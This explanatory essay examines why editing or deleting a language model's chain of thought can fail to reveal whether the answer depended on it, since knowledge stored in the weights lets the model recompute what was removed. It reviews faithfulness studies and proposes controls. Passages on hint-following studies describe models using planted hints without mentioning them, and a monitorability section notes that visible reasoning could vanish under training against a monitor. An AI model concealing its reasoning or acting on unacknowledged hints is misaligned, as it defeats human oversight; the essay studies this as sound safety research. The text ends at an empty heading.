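# How stored knowledge confounds experiments that edit a model's chain of thought

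## Editing a chain of thought, and how stored knowledge can hide the effect

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. To test whether the answer depends on this text, researchers cut it short, insert a mistake, reword it or replace it with meaningless symbols, and then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on its written reasoning, or it may have recovered the missing information from another source, often what it learned in training. In the second case, researchers can conclude little from the unchanged answer about whether the model relied on the chain in the original, unedited run.

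Readers often take a chain of thought as an explanation of the answer. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), the company has relied partly on chains to monitor its AI agents. A chain can serve that purpose only if it helped produce the answer, or at least describes what did.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using information from its weights and its context. The weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. The facts and procedures stored in them are the model's parametric knowledge. The context is all the text the model can read at that moment, including the prompt, the question and whatever it has already written of the chain. Each sentence the model writes in the chain becomes part of the context,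 so later tokens can depend on it. An experimenter who deletes that sentence changes the context but not the weights.

### The four tests of 2023

Much of the later work on editing chains of thought builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They called a chain faithful if it accurately represented the process behind the model's answer. Their main worry was post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after the conclusion is settled.

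Most of the experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned with human feedback to act as an assistant. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections: algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination (LogiQA), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), text completion (HellaSwag), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and three sets of school science questions (OpenBookQA and the easy and hard halves of ARC). The model wrote 100 chains for each question, and a fixed prompt then called for the single most likely answer. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

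In the early answering test, the experimenters made the model answer with none of its chain of thought, then with only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. They counted how often the answer matched the one the model gave with the full chain.

In the adding mistakes test, a second model wrote a faulty version of one sentence. The experimenters discarded everything after that sentence, and the original model wrote a new ending and answered. One AQuA question states that 30% of all "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asks what share of all Huhulians own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and got 7.2%. The faulty sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though the correct answer, 7.2%, was also an option and slightly closer to 6%.

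Paraphrasing tested whether a chain helps the model through information hidden from human readers in its exact wording or punctuation. A language model without access to the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from the reworded text. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the tasks.

The filler test replaced the whole chain with "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. Each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers, and the experimenters wanted to know whether this alone explained the benefit of a chain. They found that the dots did not improve accuracy.

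The results of the first two tests are the most relevant to stored knowledge. Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the chain that remained or, for mistakes, the share that came before the error. They then measured the area above the curve. This area is roughly the flip rate (the share of answers that change after an edit), averaged over all possible edit positions. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

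| Task | Early answering score | Adding mistakes score | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

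The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. Lanham and colleagues inferred from this that the amount of post-hoc reasoning varies widely between tasks. They argued that if further steps no longer change the answer, the model had probably reached its conclusion before it wrote them. They summarised the result by saying that the model relies heavily on its chain for some tasks and doesn't use it at all for others.

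They cautioned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, that each test could only help rule out one kind of failure, and that they had no independent view of the model's internal process. Many readers still inferred from an unchanged answer that the model had not used its reasoning, and that inference is weak.

The last two columns of the table suggest why. Tasks with higher question-only accuracy, which is accuracy when the model must answer immediately without a chain, have lower early answering scores, with only TruthfulQA out of order. The chain gap, which is accuracy with the chain minus question-only accuracy, tracks the score much less well. LogiQA, for example, has the second-highest score but a gap of only about one point. So the tests showed the least dependence on the chain where the model could already answer without it. On ARC Easy, they could hardly have shown much dependence,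 because the model was wrong on about 4% of questions without a chain and about 4% with one. Its two answers could therefore differ on at most about 8% of questions, however it reached them.

Lanham and colleagues suggested that AQuA and LogiQA scored high because the model had limited ability to do those tasks without a chain, and they predicted that larger models would therefore look less faithful. As predicted, on seven of the eight tasks a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They took this to mean that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. But the same numbers would appear if the larger model used its chain just as much and could also reach the same answers without it.

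The filler result no longer holds for many recent models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that counting from 1 to 300 before answering, without a chain of thought, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on synthetic tasks and saw gains of up to 13 percentage points. Truncation and corruption are still in use, and *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) lists them among the behavioural tests of faithfulness.

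### Deleting John Lennon

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is simpler and shows the problem more clearly. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the running example of a "two-hop" question, which requires two facts in sequence. The first is that John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and the second is that his spouse was Yoko Ono.

Suppose a model writes one sentence of reasoning, "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", and then answers "Yoko Ono". An experimenter deletes the sentence and makes the model answer again, and it still answers "Yoko Ono".

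Two explanations fit this result. The model may have taken Lennon's name from the chain in the original run and retrieved only his spouse's name from its weights, then retrieved both facts from its weights after the deletion. Or it may have answered from the question alone in both runs, so the sentence about Lennon made no difference. The answer does not flip in either case, so the experiment cannot show whether the model used the sentence in the original run.

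When the same information is in both the chain and the weights, the model can still use the copy in its weights after an edit removes the one in the chain. The flip rate then shows whether the model needed the chain to reach the answer, but not whether it used the chain in the unedited run.

There is good evidence that models can answer without the written name. Biran and colleagues gave six open models queries of this kind, with no chain of thought. They then took the model's internal state at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" and inserted it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. This recovered the linking entity (Lennon, in the example) for 46% to 75% of the queries answered correctly, depending on the model. The name tended to appear in early layers and the final answer in later ones, as one would expect if the model were working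 through the two facts internally.

A model can also skip Lennon. *Imagine* and Yoko Ono often appear together in text, and a model might produce her name from that association alone. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by dropping any query that the model still answered correctly when part of it was removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, warn that this may not be enough, since a model may have memorised the answer to the whole two-hop question. This matters a lot for studies of silent reasoning but less here, because a model can still give a memorised answer after its chain is deleted, just as it can give one it reasoned out silently.

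How often this happens depends on the model, and the rates have changed quickly. Balesni and colleagues say models often fail such questions when they must answer immediately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote two-hop questions designed to be hard to memorise or guess, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 9.7% of them right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% with the help of filler tokens.

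If we ran the deletion test on both models with these questions, GPT-4 would lose most of its correct answers and Gemini 3 Pro would keep many of them. The two models could still have used their chains in the same way before the deletion, so this result wouldn't show that Gemini 3 Pro relies less on what it writes. OpenAI found that reasoning without a chain improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, so this problem will probably grow.

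### Two kinds of faithfulness

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general objection in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They called editing the chain "inherently flawed" as a measure of faithfulness, because erasing a step from the context leaves the knowledge in the weights, and the model may reconstruct what the experimenter removed. They argued that edits to the chain would give a valid measure only if the model had no way to get from the question to the answer except through the chain.

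They proposed separating two properties that researchers had been calling by one name. Contextual faithfulness is how much the answer depends on the text of the chain when the weights are held fixed. Parametric faithfulness is how fully the chain states the stored knowledge that produces the model's answer. Editing the chain measures contextual faithfulness. They argued that measuring parametric faithfulness requires changing the weights, which they did by training models to unlearn individual reasoning steps.

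A chain can have either parametric or contextual faithfulness without the other. If a model silently retrieves Lennon and then Ono, and also writes both names down, its chain is parametrically faithful because it states the knowledge the model used. But deleting the chain does not change the answer, so it scores zero on contextual faithfulness. If a model instead copies an invented fact from the prompt into its chain and reasons from it, the answer may depend heavily on the chain even though nothing in the weights corresponds to that fact.

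Calling the experiments "inherently flawed" seems too strong to me, though it is a fair description of what people concluded from them. An edit does measure whether the answer depends on a piece of text, given everything else the model has available. Some fixes also don't require changing the weights. For example, the chain can include a fact that the model could not have met in training, so that the weights contain no second copy of it.

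Tutek and colleagues also pointed to an error in the other direction. A model may follow a planted mistake and drop reasoning it would otherwise have used. The flip rate would then overstate how much the original answer depended on the chain. The Huhulian case could be an example, since the model followed the false 20% even though the question still contained the 24% figure.

Other work on the same problem also uses this distinction. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) adopts both terms and adds a score for the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer.

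### Where the missing information can come from

When an edit removes information from a chain of thought, the model can recover it from three sources, one of which is its weights. This recovery is called recomputation, and an experimenter has to deal with each source separately.

In the *Imagine* example, the question names the song but not Lennon or Ono, so once the chain of thought is removed, the model has to get both names from knowledge stored in its weights during training.

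The model can often get deleted information from the question itself. In the Huhulian problem, the first sentence of the chain only repeats the question's statement that 30% of Huhulians own a television, so the model can still read that figure after the sentence is deleted. An unchanged answer would not be evidence that the model has stored anything about Huhulians.

The third source is the rest of the chain. If the model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono" and an experimenter removes only Lennon's name, the model can still copy the answer from what remains. Lanham and colleagues faced this problem in their paraphrasing test. The model almost always stated its final answer in the last steps of the chain, so paraphrasing the whole chain would have preserved the answer and made the test trivial. They therefore paraphrased only the beginning and had the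 model write the rest again.

The drawback of that solution is that when the model writes a new ending, it can restate whatever the edit removed, using the question or knowledge stored in its weights. The adding mistakes test also lets the model correct the planted error as it continues. Early answering requires the model to answer immediately, so it can recover missing information only without writing it out.

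A model can also combine information from the question with knowledge in its weights, which contain procedures as well as facts. To get 7.2% without a chain of thought, it needs 30% and 24% from the question and a method of multiplying them from its weights. Making up the facts in a question prevents a model from relying on stored facts, but not from using stored skills. The Huhulians are an invented people, so no model has learned facts about their televisions, but a model can still redo the calculation.

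Models have become much better at arithmetic without a chain of thought. Greenblatt used a program to generate arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, which a model is very unlikely to have seen with their answers. With no chain and no filler, GPT-4 solved 10.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 46.8%. Opus 4.5 solved 59.8% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times. Lanham and colleagues had seen an early form of this ability in sums of two to sixteen numbers. Answers with and without a chain matched more often for larger models and easier sums.

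## Deciding whether the study tests use of the chain or need for it

A study that edits chains of thought can test whether a model used its chain or whether it needed it. The model used its chain if it drew on the text in the unedited run. It needed the chain if it could not have reached the answer without it. Lucky guesses aside, a model that needed its chain and answered correctly must also have used it. But a model can also use a chain it doesn't need, just as people use calculators for sums they could do on paper.

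Deleting the chain of thought is a fairly direct way to test whether a model needs it. If the model still gives the same answer to one question, it may have guessed, but lucky guesses won't continue over many questions. The result applies only to the text that was deleted, since a model may need the chain as a whole without needing any one sentence in it.

The unchanged answer is much weaker evidence about use, and its strength depends almost entirely on how well the model can do without the text. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model used the sentence. If a model that used it could still recompute the name 80% of the time, an unchanged answer should lower the researcher's estimate only to 44%. If it could recompute the name only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

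Published work often conflates use of the chain with need for it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a chain necessary if changing it changes the answer, and describe this as "the model uses its CoT". *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the chain may be decorative. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which intervenes on the model's internal states at the chain's tokens, interprets a zero effect as "bypass", meaning that the model computed the answer internally without relying on the chain.

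A result from Jia and colleagues shows the risk. They used science questions where a planted hint had changed a model's answer, and measured how far its answer probabilities shifted when it lost access to its chain. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen's answers to depend more on its chain, but removing the chain shifted Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. They concluded that the measure is unreliable on its own. Recomputation may be part of the reason, because the hint stays in the prompt and the model can take the answer from it again without the chain.

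### Two rocks and a backup generator

Deleting a chain applies what philosophers and lawyers call the but-for test, to check whether the outcome would still have happened without the supposed cause. The test has two well-known weaknesses.

In overdetermination, two causes operate at once and each is enough by itself. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. If either rock had missed, the other would still have broken the bottle, so neither rock is a cause under the but-for test.

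In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would have produced in its absence. For example, a hospital runs on mains electricity and has a generator that starts if the mains fails. The lights stay on when the mains is cut, even though the mains had been powering them.

Either pattern could occur in the *Imagine* example. If the model retrieves Lennon's name from its weights while also reading it in the chain, the two copies overdetermine the answer. If it retrieves the name from its weights only when the chain is gone, the weights are a backup. In both cases, the chain was a cause of the answer.

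Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the but-for test is hard to fault when it identifies a cause, but that it misses too many causes. One repair is to change several things together. If either of two rocks would break a bottle, removing both saves it. But this alone can't distinguish an active cause from an idle backup, because cutting both the mains and the backup generator puts the lights out even if only the mains was powering them. A definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which Dyrkolbotn analyses, deals with this by letting the investigator hold other factors at their actual values. Since the generator was off, the investigator keeps it off and cuts the mains. The lights go out, so the mains counts as a cause.

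To do the same for a language model, a researcher would have to delete the written name while keeping the model's recall of Lennon unchanged from the original run. Editing the text can't do that, which is one reason some researchers intervene on internal states instead.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) brought this philosophical problem to research on how neural networks work internally. Researchers often switch off one component and see whether the output changes. Mueller argued that this method systematically misses components that are each sufficient alone. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Switching off either one barely affects the third, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. This general kind of redundancy is common in neural networks, and people can often remove large parts of a trained model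 without much loss in performance.

Preemption also occurs among attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When a researcher switches off the heads that normally do a job, some others take over. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports a result that hints at something similar for chains of thought. Switching off the internal features that were active both with and without a chain had a similarly large effect on answers in both modes, and features active only with a chain added nothing. This would be expected if the model could do much the same work with or without a chain, but it doesn't establish whether a particular fact came from the chain.

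Mueller recommended testing in both directions, by switching a component off where it is active and on where it is not. For a chain of thought, this means deleting it from a run that had one and inserting it into a run that didn't. Insertion can show that a chain is able to produce an answer even when deletion has no effect, but it doesn't show whether the chain produced the answer in the original run.

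Mueller's argument carries over only partly, because it concerns components inside a network and the written chain is an input to that network. Mueller also conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. In these models, several causes of one effect usually add up and each makes a measurable difference, which is a good reason to record the answer's probability as well as whether the answer flips. If the chain and the weights both favour "Yoko Ono", deleting the chain might lower that answer's probability from 99% to 90%, which a flip rate would miss. But Mueller warned that continuous measures such as probability do not remove the problem, and they won't help if the backup fully replaces what the edit removed.

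### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis seems to offer a way to apportion the credit. It divides the effect of one thing on another into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate step (the mediator), and a direct part, which does not. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates this with a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The natural direct effect is the effect of giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with the drug.

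A treatment's natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to its total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient.

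The opposite pattern appears when the chain is redundant. Suppose the chain reads "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono", and the model can also answer from the question and the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

| What the model can read | Answer |
|---|---|
| Question and chain | Yoko Ono |
| Question only | Yoko Ono |
| Chain only | Yoko Ono |
| Neither | Wrong |

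Removing either the question or the chain alone from the top row has no effect, while adding either one alone to the bottom row has the full effect. The model is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which row the experimenter starts from.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to twelve language models, with the problem as the treatment, the chain as the mediator and the answer as the outcome. For each problem X₀ they had GPT-4 write an altered version X₁, and they discarded poor ones by hand. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" Each version had its own chain, R₀ or R₁. They then swapped the chains. In their notation, Y₀₁ is the answer to the original problem with the altered problem's chain, and Y₁₀ is the answer to the altered problem with the original chain.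 They averaged two differences in accuracy:

- Indirect effect = Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)
- Direct effect = Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₀)

They read a high indirect effect as a sign that the model emphasises the chain, and a high direct effect as a sign that it emphasises the problem. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reasoned from chains they had written themselves:

| Task | Model | Accuracy with chain (%) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
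|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that language models "do not reliably use their intermediate reasoning steps". The mathematics results are weak evidence for that conclusion. When GPT-4 received the wrong chain, it tended to judge the steps incorrect and continue with correct ones. If the accuracies in the table are the baseline, GPT-4 still solved about 60% of the problems with the wrong chain, and ChatGPT solved about 14%. GPT-4's low indirect effect therefore partly reflects its ability to solve the problem again.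 It may have relied on its own correct chain as much as ChatGPT did.

In this design, redundancy lowers the indirect effect and tends to raise the direct effect. Swapping the chain makes it conflict with the problem, so the model has to follow one or the other. A model that can solve the problem without the chain is more able to follow the problem, whichever of the two the experimenter altered. Both scores then make the chain look unimportant, although the problem and the chain did not conflict in the ordinary run.

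Redundancy doesn't explain all of these results. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 had both the larger direct effect and the larger indirect effect. On mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B's indirect effect fell from 66.9 points for two-step problems to 37.5 for six-step ones, although longer problems should be harder to recompute, which would make the effect grow. It fell possibly because the score is a difference in accuracy, and a model that solves fewer long problems has less accuracy to lose. Paul and colleagues say that their measure does not evaluate the model's real internal reasoning.

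In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) later applied mediation analysis to information that a model's weights could not supply. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, which they had picked at random from the options the model hadn't chosen. They kept cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its chain. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question, kept the chain the model had written after seeing the hint, and checked how much likelier the hinted answer became. The effect was clearly different from zero for all three of their smaller models on all three tasks. A model can still re-solve the question and reject such a chain, which would make the effect look smaller, but it can't recall the professor's opinion from its weights.

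### A toy model of the flip rate

The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers. For each question, let u be the chance that the model reads its answer from the chain, and r the chance that it can recompute that answer after an experimenter deletes the chain. The answer flips only if the model was using the chain and then fails to recompute the answer, so the flip rate is the average of u × (1 − r) over all questions.

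Suppose two models each use their chain 90% of the time. If the first can recompute 80% of the answers, its flip rate is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the second can recompute only 5%, its flip rate is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Someone comparing these results might conclude that the second model relies on its reasoning almost five times as much as the first, when both use it equally.

Planting a wrong step can also cause the overstatement that Tutek and colleagues warned of, because the mistake may mislead a model that had been ignoring its chain. Let m be the chance that this happens, and let r now be the chance that the model recovers from the mistake. The flip rate is then the average of u × (1 − r) + (1 − u) × m. With u = 0.2, r = 0.8 and m = 0.3, it is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, which is higher than the true rate of use, 0.2. Most of these flips come from questions where the model was not using the chain.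 Overstatement is mainly a danger when use is rare. With u = 0.9 and r still at 0.8, the flip rate would be only 0.28 even if m were 1, far below the true rate of 0.9.

Some evidence suggests that overstatement occurs in practice. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, replacing a step in the text changed the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for a test that altered the model's internal states at that step. The two tests also differ in other ways, so m may not account for the whole gap.

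If use and recomputation are unrelated, researchers can correct for recomputation by measuring how often the model can do it and dividing the flip rate by (1 − average r). In the first example, this correctly gives 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9. But use and recomputation are probably related, since the chain is less useful to a model on questions it can answer without it.

Suppose the model always uses the chain and can never recompute on half the questions (u = 1, r = 0), and never uses the chain and can always recompute on the other half (u = 0, r = 1). The flip rate is 0.5 and the average r is 0.5, so the corrected figure is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0. That figure implies that the model always uses its chain, when it does so on only half the questions.

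In general, the corrected figure equals average use minus cov(u, r) / (1 − average r). It is too high when the model uses its chain mainly on questions it cannot recompute, and too low when it uses its chain mainly on questions it can. Correcting each question separately doesn't fix this, because where r is 1 the answer never flips, whatever u is, so the flip rate contains no information about use.

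It is safer to report a range for true use. For deletions, the flip rate is lower than true use by the average of u × r, which is between zero and the average r. True use therefore lies between the flip rate and the flip rate plus the average r, capped at 1. A flip rate of 0.18 and an average r of 0.8 give a range of 0.18 to 0.98, which is nearly useless. A flip rate of 0.855 and an average r of 0.05 give a range of 0.855 to 0.905. Question-only accuracy can give a rough estimate of r, so a researcher can often tell before running the edits whether the range will be narrow enough to be useful.

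### Can redundancy explain a flip rate near zero?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, argue that redundancy cannot explain the lowest scores. They removed one sentence at a time from the chains of 16 models. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, only 0.1% of removals changed its answer. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing a step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so at most 1/k of the steps should matter. They conclude that a share of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes, which they consider absurd.

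The argument does not work. If the share is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000, and two routes would satisfy that bound. The premise also assumes that the model picks one route and cannot switch. If each route is sufficient and the model can fall back on another, a single reliable backup is enough to bring the flip rate close to zero. In the toy model, u = 0.9 and r = 0.999 give a flip rate of about 0.1%. The flip rate therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4 used its chain to classify the reviews. Judging a short review is easy, and the model may well have done it without using the chain.

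Basu and Chakraborty's results for Kimi-K2.5 are harder to explain by stored knowledge. On school mathematics, its accuracy was 2% when it had to answer directly and 96% with a chain, but removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. They call this "scaffolding", meaning that having a chain helps but the particular steps are interchangeable. Since Kimi could rarely answer directly, its weights alone were not enough to make up for a missing sentence. The rest of the chain may have been, since later sentences often repeat or build on earlier results. But about 91% of Kimi's sentences were each enough to recover the answer when shown alone. It is hard to see how one sentence could so often replace a whole solution, unless the model could do more reasoning after the edit.

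### When need is the right target

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model used its chain. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted to shorten chains by cutting steps the model could do without. They adapted three quantities from Pearl's work on causation:

- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that supplying the chain would turn a wrong answer into a right one.
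- The probability of necessity is the chance that a right answer would become wrong if a corrupted step replaced the original and the model rewrote everything after it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that the answer is right with the original chain and wrong with the altered one.

Suzy's rock is fully sufficient to break the bottle and not at all necessary, which is why tests of necessity miss it.

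In practice, Yu and colleagues count a chain as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. They then replace a step, generate several new continuations, and have a second model check whether each one is valid. The replacement and its continuation must differ in meaning from the original text, so that the model can't restate what they removed. The third probability is one minus the average score of the continuations, and they drop any step for which it falls below a threshold. In one setup, this cut the average solution to a school mathematics problem from 114 tokens to 27, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Recomputation isn't a flaw in this method, because a step is safe to cut if the model can recover it by other means.

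Whether a model needs its chain of thought also matters for monitoring, when the question is whether the model could do a harmful task without visible reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that if a task takes more computation than a model can do silently, the model has to write some of it down, where a monitor can read it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models by planting hints that pointed to wrong answers on science questions. Simple hints stated the answer, and all eleven models followed them more often than chance, often without saying so. Complex hints gave a rule the model had to work through, and for most models, the rate of following the hint without saying so fell close to the level with no hint.

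The study measured need as the chain gap on the task of decoding the hint. The models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. For each combination of model and hint type, the model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time.

This habit would look reassuring in a study of use, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that it appears to be optional and could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor. A need for the chain gives firmer protection, because a model that cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning cannot hide the work just by writing less. But researchers have to measure that need for each model and task. Most of the models needed a chain to decode hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did.

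## Measuring what the model can answer without the chain

To interpret an unchanged answer, a researcher needs to know how often the model could have reached it without the chain. The standard check is a question-only control, in which the model must answer the same question immediately, with no chain of thought. This takes little compute because each reply is only a few tokens long. Running the control before making any edits also shows which questions an edit could hardly affect.

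### Running a question-only control

1. Force an immediate answer. The experimenter tells the model not to reason and, if the developer allows it, writes the opening of the reply ("Answer:") so that the answer has to come next.
2. Check that the model complied. Many recent models reason in a separate channel before they reply, and this channel must be empty.
3. Calculate the chain gap, measuring accuracy with and without the chain on the same questions.
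4. Test whether the gap could be chance. A paired test compares the number of questions the model got right only with the chain against the number it got right only without it.
5. Drop the questions that the model can answer without the chain, or keep them and report them separately.

For the first step, Greenblatt's prompt in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* included the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number" and ten problems answered in that format.

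The second step can be difficult. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let users switch its reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the opening of each reply and marked the answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. If hidden reasoning goes undetected, the model still has a chain, and the questions look easier to recompute than they are.

Question-only accuracy is a proxy for r, which in the toy model of the flip rate is the chance that the model can reproduce the answer it gave with the chain. That answer may be wrong, so it is worth recording how often the answers with and without the chain match, as well as how often each is right. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, so a question-only accuracy of 30% suggests very little ability to answer without the chain.

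### How large a gap is enough?

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, makes the chain gap a condition for interpreting any experiment that corrupts a chain. A study has what Garcia calls the question-solvability confound when

Acc(question and chain) − Acc(question only) ≤ ε

where ε is a small threshold. The model may then be answering from the question, and if its accuracy survives a corrupted chain, researchers learn nothing about the chain. Garcia therefore asks for a gap that a paired test can distinguish from zero, and only then tests whether corrupting part of the chain lowers accuracy.

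Garcia measured the gap for small open models on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on Hard-v3, a set of 60 synthetic problems designed to prevent shortcuts:

| Problems | Model | Accuracy with chain | Question-only accuracy | Chain gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.970 | 0.060 | 0.910 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Hard-v3 | Phi-3-mini | 0.800 | 0.233 | 0.567 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
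| Hard-v3 | Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.183 | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.180 |

The gap in the last row is not statistically significant. Its p-value matches that of a paired test in which the chain turned ten wrong answers right and four right answers wrong. Garcia treats Qwen's other results on Hard-v3 as descriptive only.

But Qwen could answer only 8% of these problems from the question alone, so recomputation can't have hidden much. The gap between its accuracy with and without the chain is small because Qwen did badly even with the chain. Garcia's definition doesn't distinguish this case from one where the model does well without a chain, so researchers should report both accuracies as well as the gap.

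A significant gap between accuracy with and without the chain isn't always reassuring either. On MMLU, Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy was 68% without a chain and 71% with one. With 10,000 questions, a three-point gap would easily be statistically significant, even though the model could answer most of the questions without its chain.

The gap of 0.910 on GSM8K also overstates how much Qwen gains from reasoning. Garcia supplied the chains, which ended with the answer, and other experiments in the same paper show that small models tend to copy that last line. When Qwen wrote its own chains for 200 GSM8K problems, it solved 56% of them, against 1.5% with no chain. A study that edits a model's own chains should use those chains to measure the gap.

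### A faithfulness score that tracked accuracy

Measuring how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain is a useful control, but Lanham and colleagues also used this measure to compare the faithfulness of models of different sizes. They judged a model less faithful the more often its answers matched.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Some of the smallest models had high matching rates even though they did no better than chance. They favoured particular letters, so they often picked the same option with or without a chain.

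To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked each question again without a chain, and counted how often the model picked the same letter as before:

Normalised score = (share of answers that match with and without a chain) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

The correction greatly reduced the weaker models' scores. It also showed that the scores were closely related to accuracy, which explained 74% of the variation in the normalised score but only 2.5% in the original. Bentham and colleagues doubted that a score so closely tied to accuracy could measure faithfulness. They suggested that more capable models might store the chain's information in their weights and use it even without writing it out. Tutek and colleagues raised the same objection to editing experiments a year later.

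Some of that 74% probably comes from the correction itself. Suppose a model always knows the answer to a question with four options. After a shuffle, the right answer keeps its letter a quarter of the time, so the model's score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A model that always picks "A" gets 1 / 1 = 1. The better a model does without a chain, the smaller the denominator, which raises the score regardless of how the model uses its chain.

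The original score has a milder version of the same problem, because two right answers to a question always match. If a model is right 90% of the time both with and without a chain, its answers must match on at least 80% of questions.

### Requiring the chain to be necessary

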